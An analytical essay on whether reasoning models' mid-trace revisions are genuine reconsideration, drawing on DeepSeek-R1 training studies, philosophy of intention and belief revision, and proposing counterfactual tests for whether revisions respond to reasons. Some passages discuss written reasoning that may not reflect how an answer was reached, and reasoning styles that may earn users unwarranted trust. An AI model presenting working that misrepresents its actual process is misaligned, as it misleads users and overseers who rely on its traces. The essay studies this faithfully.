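# Whether a reasoning model's mid-trace change of answer is a change of mind

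## What a mid-trace change of answer is and how it might come about

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. This working is called a *reasoning trace*. Partway through, the model may state an *intermediate answer*, write a cue word such as "wait" or "actually", and then state a different answer. Replacing an answer or a single step in this way is called a *revision*, whatever caused it.

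A model asked for 17 × 24 might split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and write 340 + 58 = 398. It might then write "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" and give 408, which is correct. A person who wrote those lines would almost certainly have noticed a mistake and changed their mind because of it. The lines alone don't show that the model did the same. A system trained on a great deal of human working, and then rewarded for right answers, could produce identical text in several other ways.

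### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the question and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one, the new token joins the text, and the computation runs again. In the notation of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, slightly simplified:

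oₜ ~ π( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁ )

Here q is the question, o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, and π is the model.

The model never deletes tokens in this loop. Once it has written 398, both that number and the faulty 58 are part of the input for every later token. A revision can only add a second answer after the first, and whatever comes next depends on both.

The words are also an incomplete record of the computation. To produce each token, the model processes the text through many layers of internal values, called activations, which can carry information that is not yet in the text. Sampling adds chance, so on another run the same model may write 68 as its first answer to the same question and have nothing to revise.

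### Rewarding the final answer

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working without such a prompt. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with an *outcome reward*, a signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right.

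The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and presented in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two rewards used in the training. On maths problems, the first gave 1 for a final answer that matched the reference and 0 for any other answer. The second rewarded the model for putting its working between the required tags. Neither depended on the quality of the working. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, but the researchers left out any request to reflect because they wanted to see what would develop without one.

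The update rule compares attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of outputs, each output i receives a reward rᵢ, and its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and six of them end in 408. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. As Liu and colleagues explain, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If one of the six right attempts contained the 398, the "Wait" and the 408, training raises the probability of all three, including the mistaken 398. Training can separate tokens that help from tokens that merely appear alongside them only over very many attempts, and it does little to discourage a cue word that neither helps nor hurts.

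During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues also tracked ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their combined count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after about step 8,000. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the added length may come not from more thought but from a bias in the update formula, which penalizes wrong answers less the longer they are.

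### The "aha moment" of January 2025

In a famous trace from this training run, an intermediate version of R1-Zero has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. It squares twice and reaches the quartic x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The printed excerpt then skips some text and resumes with the line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model proposes to reevaluate step by step, copies out the original equation, and squares both sides again. The excerpt ends as the model is about to square a second time.

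Guo and colleagues wrote of this passage that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone". They claimed that it had learned to give a problem more thinking time by reevaluating its first approach, and that this kind of behaviour arose without anyone programming it. They called the passage an aha moment for themselves as well as for the model, and concluded that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies by itself.

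The excerpt is too little evidence for that. The quartic is correct, as expanding (a − x²)² = a + x confirms, and the restart repeats the same squaring. The excerpt gives no answer before or after the "aha". To solve the problem, the model still had to factor the quartic into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) and check which roots satisfy the original equation, and the excerpt shows neither step. The omitted text may contain a mistake, but in the printed lines the best-known "aha moment" is a restart, and it isn't clear that it corrected anything.

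Later work also weakened the idea that the reward had created the behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any reinforcement learning, and found "Aha" and "wait" already in its responses. One response, on Pascal's triangle, includes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in the middle of a calculation. The behaviour may have come from the base model's training text. A later version of the DeepSeek paper acknowledges that the web pages in that text included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

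The "wait, aha" tone can appear before the training that supposedly produced it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also cites a replication of R1-style training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never took on that tone.

The original reading still spread. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes it as the belief that such models have sudden realisations that imply an intrinsic capacity for self-correction, and calls the supporting evidence anecdotal. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, calls it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

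### Replacing, checking and switching

A cue word can introduce quite different kinds of text. In the 17 × 24 case, the model replaces one answer with another. Very often, though, the model rechecks its answer and keeps it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace from DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor of R1-Zero, on a primary-school problem: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, so how many bolts does it take in total? The model reaches 3. It writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and gets 3 again, then writes "hold on, let me think again" and gets the same result. After "Alternatively", it considers whether "half" could mean half of the total, rejects the idea, and again gets 3. The paper calls this repeated rechecking *rumination*.

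A model can also switch method. In another of their examples, eight people sit at a round table and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 120 × 6 = 720, which is correct. Then it tries fixing Pierre's seat with the other two on either side of him, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle, and gets 240. Both the conflict and the question of which number is right appear in the trace. R1 returns to 240 several cycles later, and later still gets 480. A switch of method may confirm the old answer, as 17 × 25 − 17 = 408 would confirm 408, or it may produce a different one, which doesn't replace the old answer just by appearing in the trace.

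Researchers draw these distinctions differently, so their numbers don't measure the same thing. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count a *shift* when a model abandons one strategy for a qualitatively different one. Correcting 58 to 68 within the same calculation would probably not qualify, so their figure of about 6.31% of traces doesn't estimate how often answers change. Marjanović and colleagues use a broader unit, the *reconstruction cycle*, which includes rechecks, new methods and new answers.

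*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) separates *verification*, in which the model checks intermediate results, from *backtracking*, in which it "actively identifies errors" and explicitly revises its earlier method. This definition of backtracking includes the cause of the revision, so the labeller, the language model GPT-4o, has to decide from the text alone whether the model identified an error.

### Four histories for one line

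At least four causal histories fit "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408".

- The slip drove the change. As the model processed "340 + 58", its internal computation registered that 58 doesn't match 17 × 4, and the mismatch raised the probability of "Wait" and of the right product. Had the line read 340 + 68 = 408, no correction would have followed. Had the slip been in 17 × 20, the model would have repaired that product instead.
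- The model had already settled on 408 internally. It could have computed or recalled the product from the question alone, before or while it wrote 398. The text then catches up with the computation, and "17 × 4 is 68" is a justification that suits the destination.
- The cue word came by habit. Training had made "Wait" likely after any stated result, right or wrong. With the word on the page, a natural continuation is another go at the sum, and this one happened to succeed.
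- The correction was idle. The model wrote it, for whatever reason, but the final answer didn't depend on it and would have been 408 anyway.

The habit explanation is easy to underrate because retrying out of habit can look a lot like error detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets such products right nine times in ten, writes "Wait" after three results in ten regardless of whether they are right, and then tries afresh with the same odds. In 1,000 problems it makes 100 slips, retries 30 of them and fixes 27. Anyone who looks only at traces with a slip followed by "Wait" will see a repair rate of 90%. But the model also retries 270 of its 900 right answers and spoils 27, so its overall accuracy stays at 90%. Real retries are not independent draws, since the old answer stays in the text, but looking only at the slips is misleading there too.

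The histories can also mix. Noticing, prior settlement and habit are rival explanations of what produced the revision, while idleness concerns what the revision did afterwards, so it can accompany any of them. Noticing and prior settlement can overlap, since someone who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 and sees 398 on the page has good reason to look for a slip. A model that found the slip would differ from one that merely had the answer already in that the particular bad step, the 58, affected what it wrote next.

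Researchers disagree about which kind of account to expect. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, discussing a proof by one of the company's models, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the tokens of a trace make a correct continuation easier to retrieve, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory, and that their meaning may be irrelevant. If so, "17 × 4 is 68" might help the model reach 408 without being its reason for changing the answer.

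### Whose traces anyone can study

Researchers need the trace itself to tell these histories apart. For many experiments they must also edit the trace and let the model continue, and to look inside the model they need its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released o1, the 2024 model that started the trend, without its traces or its weights. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model to expose its traces. Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss later exposed theirs too.

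The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish raw traces. OpenAI has not done so for its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. The company then released a "rewritten summary" of the trace, which two human experts had prepared with another OpenAI model. A good summary leaves out abandoned answers and stray cue words.

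Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, and much of it from small ones. DeepSeek made several of these by *distillation*, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on text that R1 had written. The distilled models learned to write "Wait" by imitating R1. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for instance, analyses the versions with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

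R1 learned the manner partly from examples. Before its reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned it on thousands of traces, some of which they obtained by prompting for reflection and verification, and human annotators helped to rework them into a conversational style. In the later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues write that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and they warn that such patterns may lead users to place unwarranted trust in the model. A phrase learned from examples can still contribute to a calculation, so this history doesn't decide among the four stories, but it makes the habit story a real possibility for the very models whose internals researchers can study. Results from these models may not hold for the newest closed systems. Every researcher interviewed for the Quanta Magazine essay granted this about negative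 findings, especially those on smaller open models.

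## What philosophers require for reconsideration

On the best-developed philosophical account of how people change their minds, they reopen questions mostly out of habit, and can be perfectly reasonable in doing so. So even if training has made "Wait" habitual for a model, that alone may not rule out a real change of mind in what follows.

*Reconsideration* means reopening a settled question and settling it again based on reasons. Some philosophers study how people reconsider plans about what to do, and others study how people reconsider beliefs about what is true. Reasoning traces contain revisions of both kinds.

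### Standards, training and criticism

Annette Baier (1979), in *Mind and change of mind*, asked what abilities a creature needs to be able to change its mind. She thought that, besides pursuing goals intelligently, it must be able to conform to rules and standards and to judge when and how they apply. In her view, it must also have conventions and be sensitive to training and criticism, but it doesn't need language.

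Arithmetic supplies an obvious standard, since 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. A creature would be using the abilities on Baier's list if it replaced 58 with 68 because 58 broke the rule for multiplying, but not if it simply tended to write a second number after a first, even if the second number was often better.

Baier also distinguished a "mind", which is sensitive to criticism, from self-conscious "reason", which can critically examine criticism itself. A pupil needs only a mind in this sense to take a correction, but needs reason to ask whether the correction was right. Only reason requires specifically linguistic conventions.

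This makes language models hard to judge. An observer can see an animal or a small child respond to correction before it can talk about mistakes. A language model learns the vocabulary of self-criticism from human text, so its use of that vocabulary is poor evidence of the sensitivity Baier had in mind. Her conditions also concern general abilities, so a model could meet all of them and still produce a particular "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" without using any of those abilities.

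### Settled questions and the habits that reopen them

For single episodes, the fullest account is Michael Bratman's planning theory, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman argues that people form intentions about the future, rather than deciding each matter as it arises, because deliberation takes time and effort and because they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. If he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, for example, he has settled whether to fly and only has to decide how to reach the airport. His other plans limit his options, since meeting an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine but still lets him take a cab or a bus afterward.

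Plans can serve this purpose only if they are stable. A person who intends to do something is therefore normally disposed not to reconsider unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and sometimes resists reconsidering even when a belief has changed. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs, with no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because reconsidering a plan takes time and can upset other plans that the person has already fitted around it.

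Someone who comes to believe that they can't do what they intend has to reconsider, while someone who finds a further reason for their plan normally has no cause to. Bratman calls the new beliefs that fall between these *prima facie triggers*. Suppose a man has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. He learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing, or finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if he would then change his plan and the improvement would outweigh the time and effort of thinking it through again.

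According to Bratman, people can't stop every time to work out whether to reconsider, so they usually just reconsider or carry on out of habit. These *habits of reconsideration* include policies and strategies, as well as psychological mechanisms of salience and problem detection. He evaluates the habit first, then judges each episode by the habit behind it. If the habit's expected long-run effect on the person's rational desires is good enough, it was reasonable not to reconsider when the habit led them to carry on. A habit is valuable partly because it helps people coordinate, since it's easier to make plans with a friend who doesn't reopen a lunch date at every excuse.

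Justifying single acts by general habits runs into a well-known difficulty. J. J. C. Smart raised it against rule utilitarians, who keep to a rule because of its good consequences. If they can see that breaking the rule would be better this time, keeping to it looks like "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman replies by letting habits decide only the cases that are not obvious. On his view, someone must reconsider when it is obvious to them that doing so would be worth it and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement.

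In the 17 × 24 example, if the model's computation registers that 58 isn't 17 × 4, the case resembles an obligation to reconsider, because nobody can rationally stand by a total while seeing that one of its parts is wrong. A routine "Wait" after an answer that shows no sign of trouble is harder to classify. The habits Bratman describes respond to a change in what the person believes, and here there may be none. Rechecking every plan would look unstable, but checking a sum twice is much more ordinary, which is one reason not to apply the planning theory directly to calculations.

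Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, gives a more deflationary explanation, arguing that the stability of intentions can be understood as a by-product of scheduling. Any real system takes time to reason, so it has to do some tasks before others, and a person who hasn't reopened a question may be busy with something else. Similarly, when a trace carries 398 forward for several lines, the model may have settled on 398 in some sense, or its computation may just have moved on to the next step. If the question was never settled, a later change to 408 finishes the calculation and is not a reconsideration.

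Smith and Bratman also disagree about machines. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner can drop the exception for obvious cases, because the designer can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works well enough in the long run, without having to defend it to a reflective agent who can see that it is failing in the present case. Smith answers that people can't override all their rules of practical reasoning by reflection either, so their supposed capacity to evaluate their own reasoning doesn't set them apart from artificial reasoners.

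Training with an outcome reward is a little like Bratman's designer, because it strengthens whatever increases reward on average. But it also leaves harmless habits in place, so a model's habit of writing "Wait" does not necessarily increase reward.

### Changing one's mind when nothing new has come in

No new evidence arrives from outside while a model works on 17 × 24. Philosophers have debated similar cases in human planning, starting from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them sick but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink, and everyone could foresee this. Edward McClennen holds that a resolute person would form the intention, stick to it and drink. Bratman thinks drinking would be silly by the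 afternoon and the person should drop the plan.

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) focuses more on ordinary temptation. According to Ginet's review of the book, Holton agrees with Bratman about habits for ordinary intentions. Holton goes further on resolutions, the intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have. He thinks it is reasonable to have a general habit of not reconsidering resolutions without new information, and this explains why it is rational to keep an ordinary resolution when temptation comes.

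Holton wants such a habit because temptation affects judgement. Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that, on Holton's view, a smoker who gives in typically doesn't believe at that moment that she ought to refrain. Her opinion of what is best has shifted, partly because she expects to give in and would like to think well of herself. If she reopens the question in that state, she will probably get the wrong answer and find it convincing. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. A person can be weak-willed in this sense while doing what they now think best.

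All this depends on a difference between reconsidering a resolution and just thinking about it. The smoker can remember her resolution, and even go over her reasons for it, without treating the matter as open. Some critics doubt that the difference holds under real temptation. Sarah Paul, whom Liberman quotes, argues that a temptation puts a practical proposal before the mind, and that this is enough to raise the question. Holton's safeguard is a second intention, not to let the first be deflected. Liberman argues that this second intention will give way along with the first. If the cigarette seems to give the smoker a reason to smoke, and she can't rationally smoke without reopening her resolution, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to reopen it. Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire.

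The distinction matters for traces because, in much of the text that follows a cue word, the model may be thinking about its answer without any possibility of changing it. R1 wrote that it wanted to make sure it wasn't making a mistake about the bolts of fiber, and then got 3 again. It worded this as an open question, but the question was open only if the recheck could have produced an answer other than 3.

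Judgement shift raises a different worry. A model that abandons a correct answer will usually write a reason for doing so, and that reason may be as much a product of the drift as the new answer is. Ginet points out that a person who resolves to resist temptation can already say that a later change of view would be a "shift to error", while a person who faces the toxin can say that the later change would be correct. The cases differ in whether the change is right by the person's earlier values and beliefs, regardless of how convincing it feels at the time. The comparison is easier still in arithmetic, because the answer can be checked independently.

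### What should reopen a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied Bratman's theory in computer science, using it to design a planning agent with limited resources. By default the agent ignores options that conflict with its plans, but a component called the *filter override* can make it consider some of them. The 1988 paper left open how the override should select those options, and Cariani tries to answer that question in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

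He separates the question of when to reconsider from the question of how to repair the rest of a plan after changing part of it. Someone who gives up a Broadway trip for a concert in Washington should also cancel the New York hotel. Similarly, in the multiplication, a model that changed 58 to 68 but left the total at 398 would have reconsidered the right step but failed to repair the rest.

The override must take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. It must also be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation will conclude, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. A well-designed agent will therefore sometimes reopen a question and return to its old answer. So when R1 rechecks a sum and gets the same result, the wasted effort doesn't by itself show that the trigger was bad. A trace also roughly meets the effort requirement,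 since "Wait" is a single token and the working after it may run to hundreds.

Much of the research on such overrides uses Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes to score points while new holes keep appearing. Kinny and Georgeff had some agents reconsider at every tick of the clock, some after a fixed number of ticks, and some only when they had finished what they were doing. The agents that never reconsidered partway did better when the grid changed slowly, and the ones that reconsidered constantly did better when it changed very fast. Cariani accepts the finding but thinks reconsidering on a timer is too crude, because an agent should also respond to what has changed.

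Pollack and Ringuette's agent reopens its plan when a new hole is worth more points than the current one by a set margin. This rule works in the game but is too narrow for a general theory, since points are not always what matters. Cariani rejects generalising it to a comparison of how desirable the two options are overall, because working that out more or less amounts to deliberating. The test would therefore take about as much effort as the deliberation it was meant to avoid.

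Schut and colleagues treat the decision whether to reconsider as *metareasoning*, or reasoning about whether to reason. One of their agents divides its average distance from places on the grid by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is larger than its distance to the hole it is heading for. For example, that hole might be 4 steps away and the average distance 6. If the agent estimates that one new hole has appeared, the result is 6 and it keeps its plan. If it estimates three, the result is 2 and it deliberates again.

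Cariani doubts that these are good estimates of anything's desirability. His deeper objection is to the label "metareasoning." If the word means a dedicated faculty for managing thought, this agent lacks one, because it only runs a simple test on its surroundings. If the word covers any process that starts or stops reasoning, every reconsideration qualifies and the label explains nothing. The objection also applies to descriptions of traces. Calling "Wait, let me check" metacognition may mean only that something caused the model to go over its work again.

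Cariani's own proposal relies on the separate factors that make options desirable, which he calls determinants. The agent consults only those that it can know at little or no cost. It reopens a plan when an alternative does much better on at least one of them:

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the score on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. Suppose the agent is heading for a 3-point hole, a 7-point hole appears, and the threshold for points is 2. The difference of 4 exceeds the threshold, so the agent deliberates. It may still keep going to the first hole if the new one is too far away. Distance can also have a threshold, so an unusually close hole might make the agent deliberate too.

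This proposal fits a switch of method well. A model halfway through a long expansion might detect that a factorisation would be much shorter, since a test that takes little computation could pick up a difference in length. The proposal fits a corrected sum poorly, because 398 is wrong, and 408 doesn't replace it by scoring better on some desirable dimension. It also doesn't describe a model that writes "Wait" after a certain share of its results, regardless of what they are. That behaviour is closer to Kinny and Georgeff's timers, and their experiments suggest that such blind rechecking could still be useful, more so for a model that often makes slips than for one that rarely does.

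### One change of belief and thirty

Correcting a sum is more like changing a belief than changing a plan. Many philosophers assume that people who shape their beliefs by reasoning must endorse those beliefs, or at least be rationally committed to endorsing them. Against this, Leite (2018), in *Changing One's Mind*, argues that a fully self-conscious change of mind requires the ability to knowingly hold a belief without endorsing it as true or well supported. Someone might believe that a neighbour stole their bicycle, realise that the evidence is worthless, and notice that they still believe it. They can deliberately try to change the belief only if they can recognise it as both theirs and unsupported.

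A trace can look much like this. The 398 stays on the page while the text that follows casts doubt on it. But a written number is not itself a belief, and whether the model had one is a separate question. Leite's condition is also demanding, because it concerns changes of mind that are self-conscious from start to finish. People often correct slips in addition without noticing that they still believe the old total. A model could likewise fail to meet Leite's condition and still correct its sums for good reasons.

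Elise Woodard, in *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, considers repeated changes of mind. Fran and Tom are history enthusiasts who have studied the same evidence about Amelia Earhart's death. For the first half of June, Tom believes that she died in a plane crash. He then reassesses the evidence and believes for the rest of the month that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran reassesses the evidence and switches between the two beliefs every day. Neither gains or loses evidence about Earhart. Tom seems fine, perhaps even admirably open-minded, but Fran does not.

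Woodard explains that Fran has been collecting evidence about herself. Each switch is evidence that her next view won't last and that she is a poor judge of this question. At some point she should stop and suspend judgement. If she goes on believing in the crash while expecting to drop the belief tomorrow, she favours today's opinion over tomorrow's for no good reason. Tom has changed his mind only once, and a single mistake is weak evidence of how reliable he is.

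Woodard argues that Fran's fault is more than wasted time. He imagines Anya, who receives $100 each time she genuinely changes her mind about some theoretical matter. Anya earns a lot by switching constantly, but her beliefs are still in worse and worse shape. Reopening the question isn't the fault either. If Fran had reached the same view every day, she might have been wasting her time, but it's far from clear that anything would be wrong with her belief.

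Frequent changes of mind can be reasonable too. The evidence may be so complicated that each review reveals something new, or the person may have reason to think they improve with each attempt. In Woodard's extreme case, a perfectly reliable god tells someone that they always reach the truth after ten changes of mind. She also cites studies of exams in which people who rethought and changed an answer were more likely to get it right, despite the common advice to stick with a first instinct.

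R1's attempt at the round-table problem, in which its answer went from 720 to 240 and later to 480, is closer to Fran's case than to Tom's. The evidence was fixed, and the model's input included its record of switching. By Woodard's standard, each further switch should have lowered confidence in the next answer, unless the new attempt revealed something the earlier ones had missed. If a model's confidence stayed as high after the fourth answer as after the first, it would fail to reflect the evidence about the model's reliability, even if each revision looked sensible on its own.

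Her argument applies only to people who *redeliberate*, meaning they go through the reasons again, consciously or not. She contrasts this with *jumping*, where someone switches from one belief to another as if by a coin toss. In Woodard's example, Whimsical Wendy jumps to the belief that the evidence supports, while Careful Cal reasons thoughtfully and gets it wrong. It seems perverse to call Wendy the more rational of the two.

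Jumping is a practical concern with language models because they sample their tokens randomly, and written working doesn't rule it out.

### What triggers a reconsideration and what settles it

A bookkeeper adds up every column a second time on Friday afternoons, whether or not anything looks wrong. Her only reason for rechecking any particular column is that it is Friday. One week the totals differ, so she goes through the entries, finds a 5 that should have been a 6, and corrects it. She reopened the question out of habit and settled it by finding the misread figure. She has clearly reconsidered the total, even though she does the same check every week.

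Bratman's habits and Cariani's filter override concern the *trigger* of a reconsideration, which is whatever leads someone to reopen a question. Woodard's contrast between redeliberating and jumping concerns what *settles* it, which is whatever determines the answer they then reach. A habitual "Wait" therefore neither disqualifies the revision that follows nor counts in its favour, because the model may go on to either redeliberate or jump.

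What happens after the trigger can also affect accuracy. The invented model retries three results in ten at random and spoils as many answers as it repairs, 27 of each. If it compared the workings whenever its two results differed, and picked the correct one two times in three, it would repair 18 answers and spoil only 9. It would then finish with 909 right answers in 1,000 instead of 900. The improvement would come entirely from the comparison, because the trigger would still be random.

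The opposite failure is also possible. A model's computation might register a problem with 340 + 58 and make "Wait" more likely as a result, but the model might then write that 17 × 4 is 78. The error would have led to the "Wait", but the reasons would not have determined the new answer.

Claims about revisions therefore need different evidence depending on how much they assert. The claim that a model noticed its mistake is about what triggered the revision, so it is false if the model was retrying out of habit. Even then, the model may have reconsidered its answer, as long as the new answer depended on the reasons, so that suitably different reasons would have led to a different one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* combines the two claims by defining backtracking as identifying an error and then revising the method. A labeller who applied this definition to the bookkeeper's Friday routine would have to say,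 wrongly, that she found the error before she started looking.

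## How to test whether a revision responds to reasons

The claim that a model changed 398 to 408 because of the slip implies something about what it would have written if the slip had been different or absent. The most detailed theory of this kind of responsiveness comes from the free will debate, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do.

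### Keeping the mechanism and changing the reasons

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines turning his car to the right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. He never tries, so the fault doesn't affect how he steers. Fischer concludes that he controls the turn even though the car could not have gone anywhere else. Harry Frankfurt's cases apply the idea to choices. Someone is ready to interfere with a person's brain if the person shows any inclination to choose differently, but the person makes the expected choice without interference.

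If that person had had an excellent reason to choose differently, the interference would still have made them choose the same way. This tells us almost nothing about how they actually chose. Fischer therefore holds fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, meaning roughly the way the action came about, and asks how it would respond to different reasons. Here, that mechanism is ordinary reasoning without interference.

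Responding to reasons takes two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the ability to choose and act according to them. A smoker who sees every reason to stop but carries on is receptive to those reasons without acting on them.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, distinguish three grades of responsiveness. A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the person to recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza think this demands too much, and it would excuse everyone who acts against their better judgement. A weakly responsive mechanism needs only one possible situation in which the person would recognise and act on such a reason, which demands too little. McKenna discusses Edwina, who helps Edward and would have refrained only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. She would be no more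 sensible if she also responded to other reasons of this sort, such as a smell of garlic.

Moderate responsiveness lies between the two. It requires the situations in which the person recognises reasons to form an understandable pattern, as Todd and Tognazzini explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008). Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If they could see this but not that $6 million would also be too much, their receptivity would be hard to understand. For reactivity, one situation is still enough, because Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism that can react to any reason can react to all of them. Many critics reject this claim. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports a case that Alfred Mele constructed against it, and Fischer has since said that he could give up the claim and keep the rest of the theory.

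### What carries over to revisions

Fischer and Ravizza were interested in praise and blame, so some of their theory has no use here. For example, they require receptivity to moral reasons, which arithmetic doesn't involve. They also require the mechanism to be the person's own, because secret brain manipulation could give someone a perfectly responsive mechanism without making them responsible for the results. On Fischer's view, this ownership depends partly on how people see themselves. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent who is committed to what it does, and that language models only reproduce statistical patterns without grasping meaning. Even if that is right, a correction can depend on an error without anyone deserving credit for the correction.

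The method carries over well to models. Experimenters keep the process fixed, change the reasons, and look for a sensible pattern in the results. In one respect this works better for models than for people, because experimenters can restore exactly the same text, change one digit and run the model again. But they often can't tell from the text alone whether a failure is one of receptivity or reactivity. A model that leaves 58 uncorrected may have failed to register the slip, or may have registered it and carried on.

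Some philosophers think models already meet a version of the standard. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, writes that current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for a person whose friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles such cases, so a model has to weigh considerations in context. Sekatskaya thinks weak responsiveness is sufficient, for people as well as for machines.

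A weak standard is easy to meet, particularly for a system that samples its words. Such a system gives some probability to a vast number of continuations, so there will nearly always be some situation in which it happens to correct a mistake. The invented model that retried three results in ten at random corrected 27 slips. Weak reactivity also requires the agent to act differently *for* the reason in question, but one correction can't show that this happened. Even if models have a general ability to respond to reasons, a model may not have used it when it wrote a particular "Wait".

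### Four tests

The four tests below adapt Fischer and Ravizza's ideas, which were not about language models, to revisions in a model's reasoning. The tests include formulas that an experimenter could estimate by running the model many times.

*Trigger sensitivity* is the extent to which a model revises more often when there is an error than when there is none:

T = P(revise | error) − P(revise | no error)

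In the multiplication example, this means comparing many continuations of 340 + 58 = 398 with many continuations of 340 + 68 = 408. The philosopher David Lewis treated causes that work by chance in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he held that one event depends on another if the first would have had a much lower chance of happening without the second.

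*Content sensitivity* is the extent to which the thing the model revises, and what it changes it to, depend on which error was made. For a given step s, one measure is:

C = P(singles out s | revises, error in s) − P(singles out s | revises, error elsewhere)

If the slip is 78 instead of 58, the total becomes 418, and the model should lower the second product instead of raising it. If the slip is in 17 × 20 instead, so that the line reads 350 + 68 = 418, the total is the same, but the model should correct the 350 and leave the 68 alone. A model that had only detected that 418 was ten too high could not tell these two cases apart. The test has to measure which step the model singles out, because redoing the whole calculation would fix the slip wherever it was.

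*Uptake* is the extent to which the final answer depends on the revision. For a revision that ends in answer a:

U = P(final answer is a | revision present) − P(final answer is a | revision removed)

An experimenter could delete "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" and ask for the final answer immediately. If the model gave 408 just as often, the written correction would seem not to have affected the answer. The experimenter could also change the correction to end in 409. If the model then answered 409, that would show uptake but count against its trigger sensitivity, because it would have missed the new mistake.

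*Range* is the extent to which these sensitivities hold across different kinds of error, including unfamiliar ones:

R = share of error kinds for which T and C both exceed a chosen threshold

Besides wrong products, the errors tested might include a dropped carry or a misreading of the question as 17 × 42. An unfamiliar case could be the same problem in base nine, where 17 × 4 is 71 and 68 would be the error. A model that only changes numbers to match familiar products would leave the 68 alone, and might change a correct 71 to 68.

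Coates and Swenson argue that people have more control over an action when the situations in which the mechanism behind it would respond to reasons are similar to the actual one. By that standard, catching a mistaken 78 is better evidence of how a model handled a 58 than catching a mistake in base nine. The base-nine test is still useful because the model is less likely to have memorised the correction.

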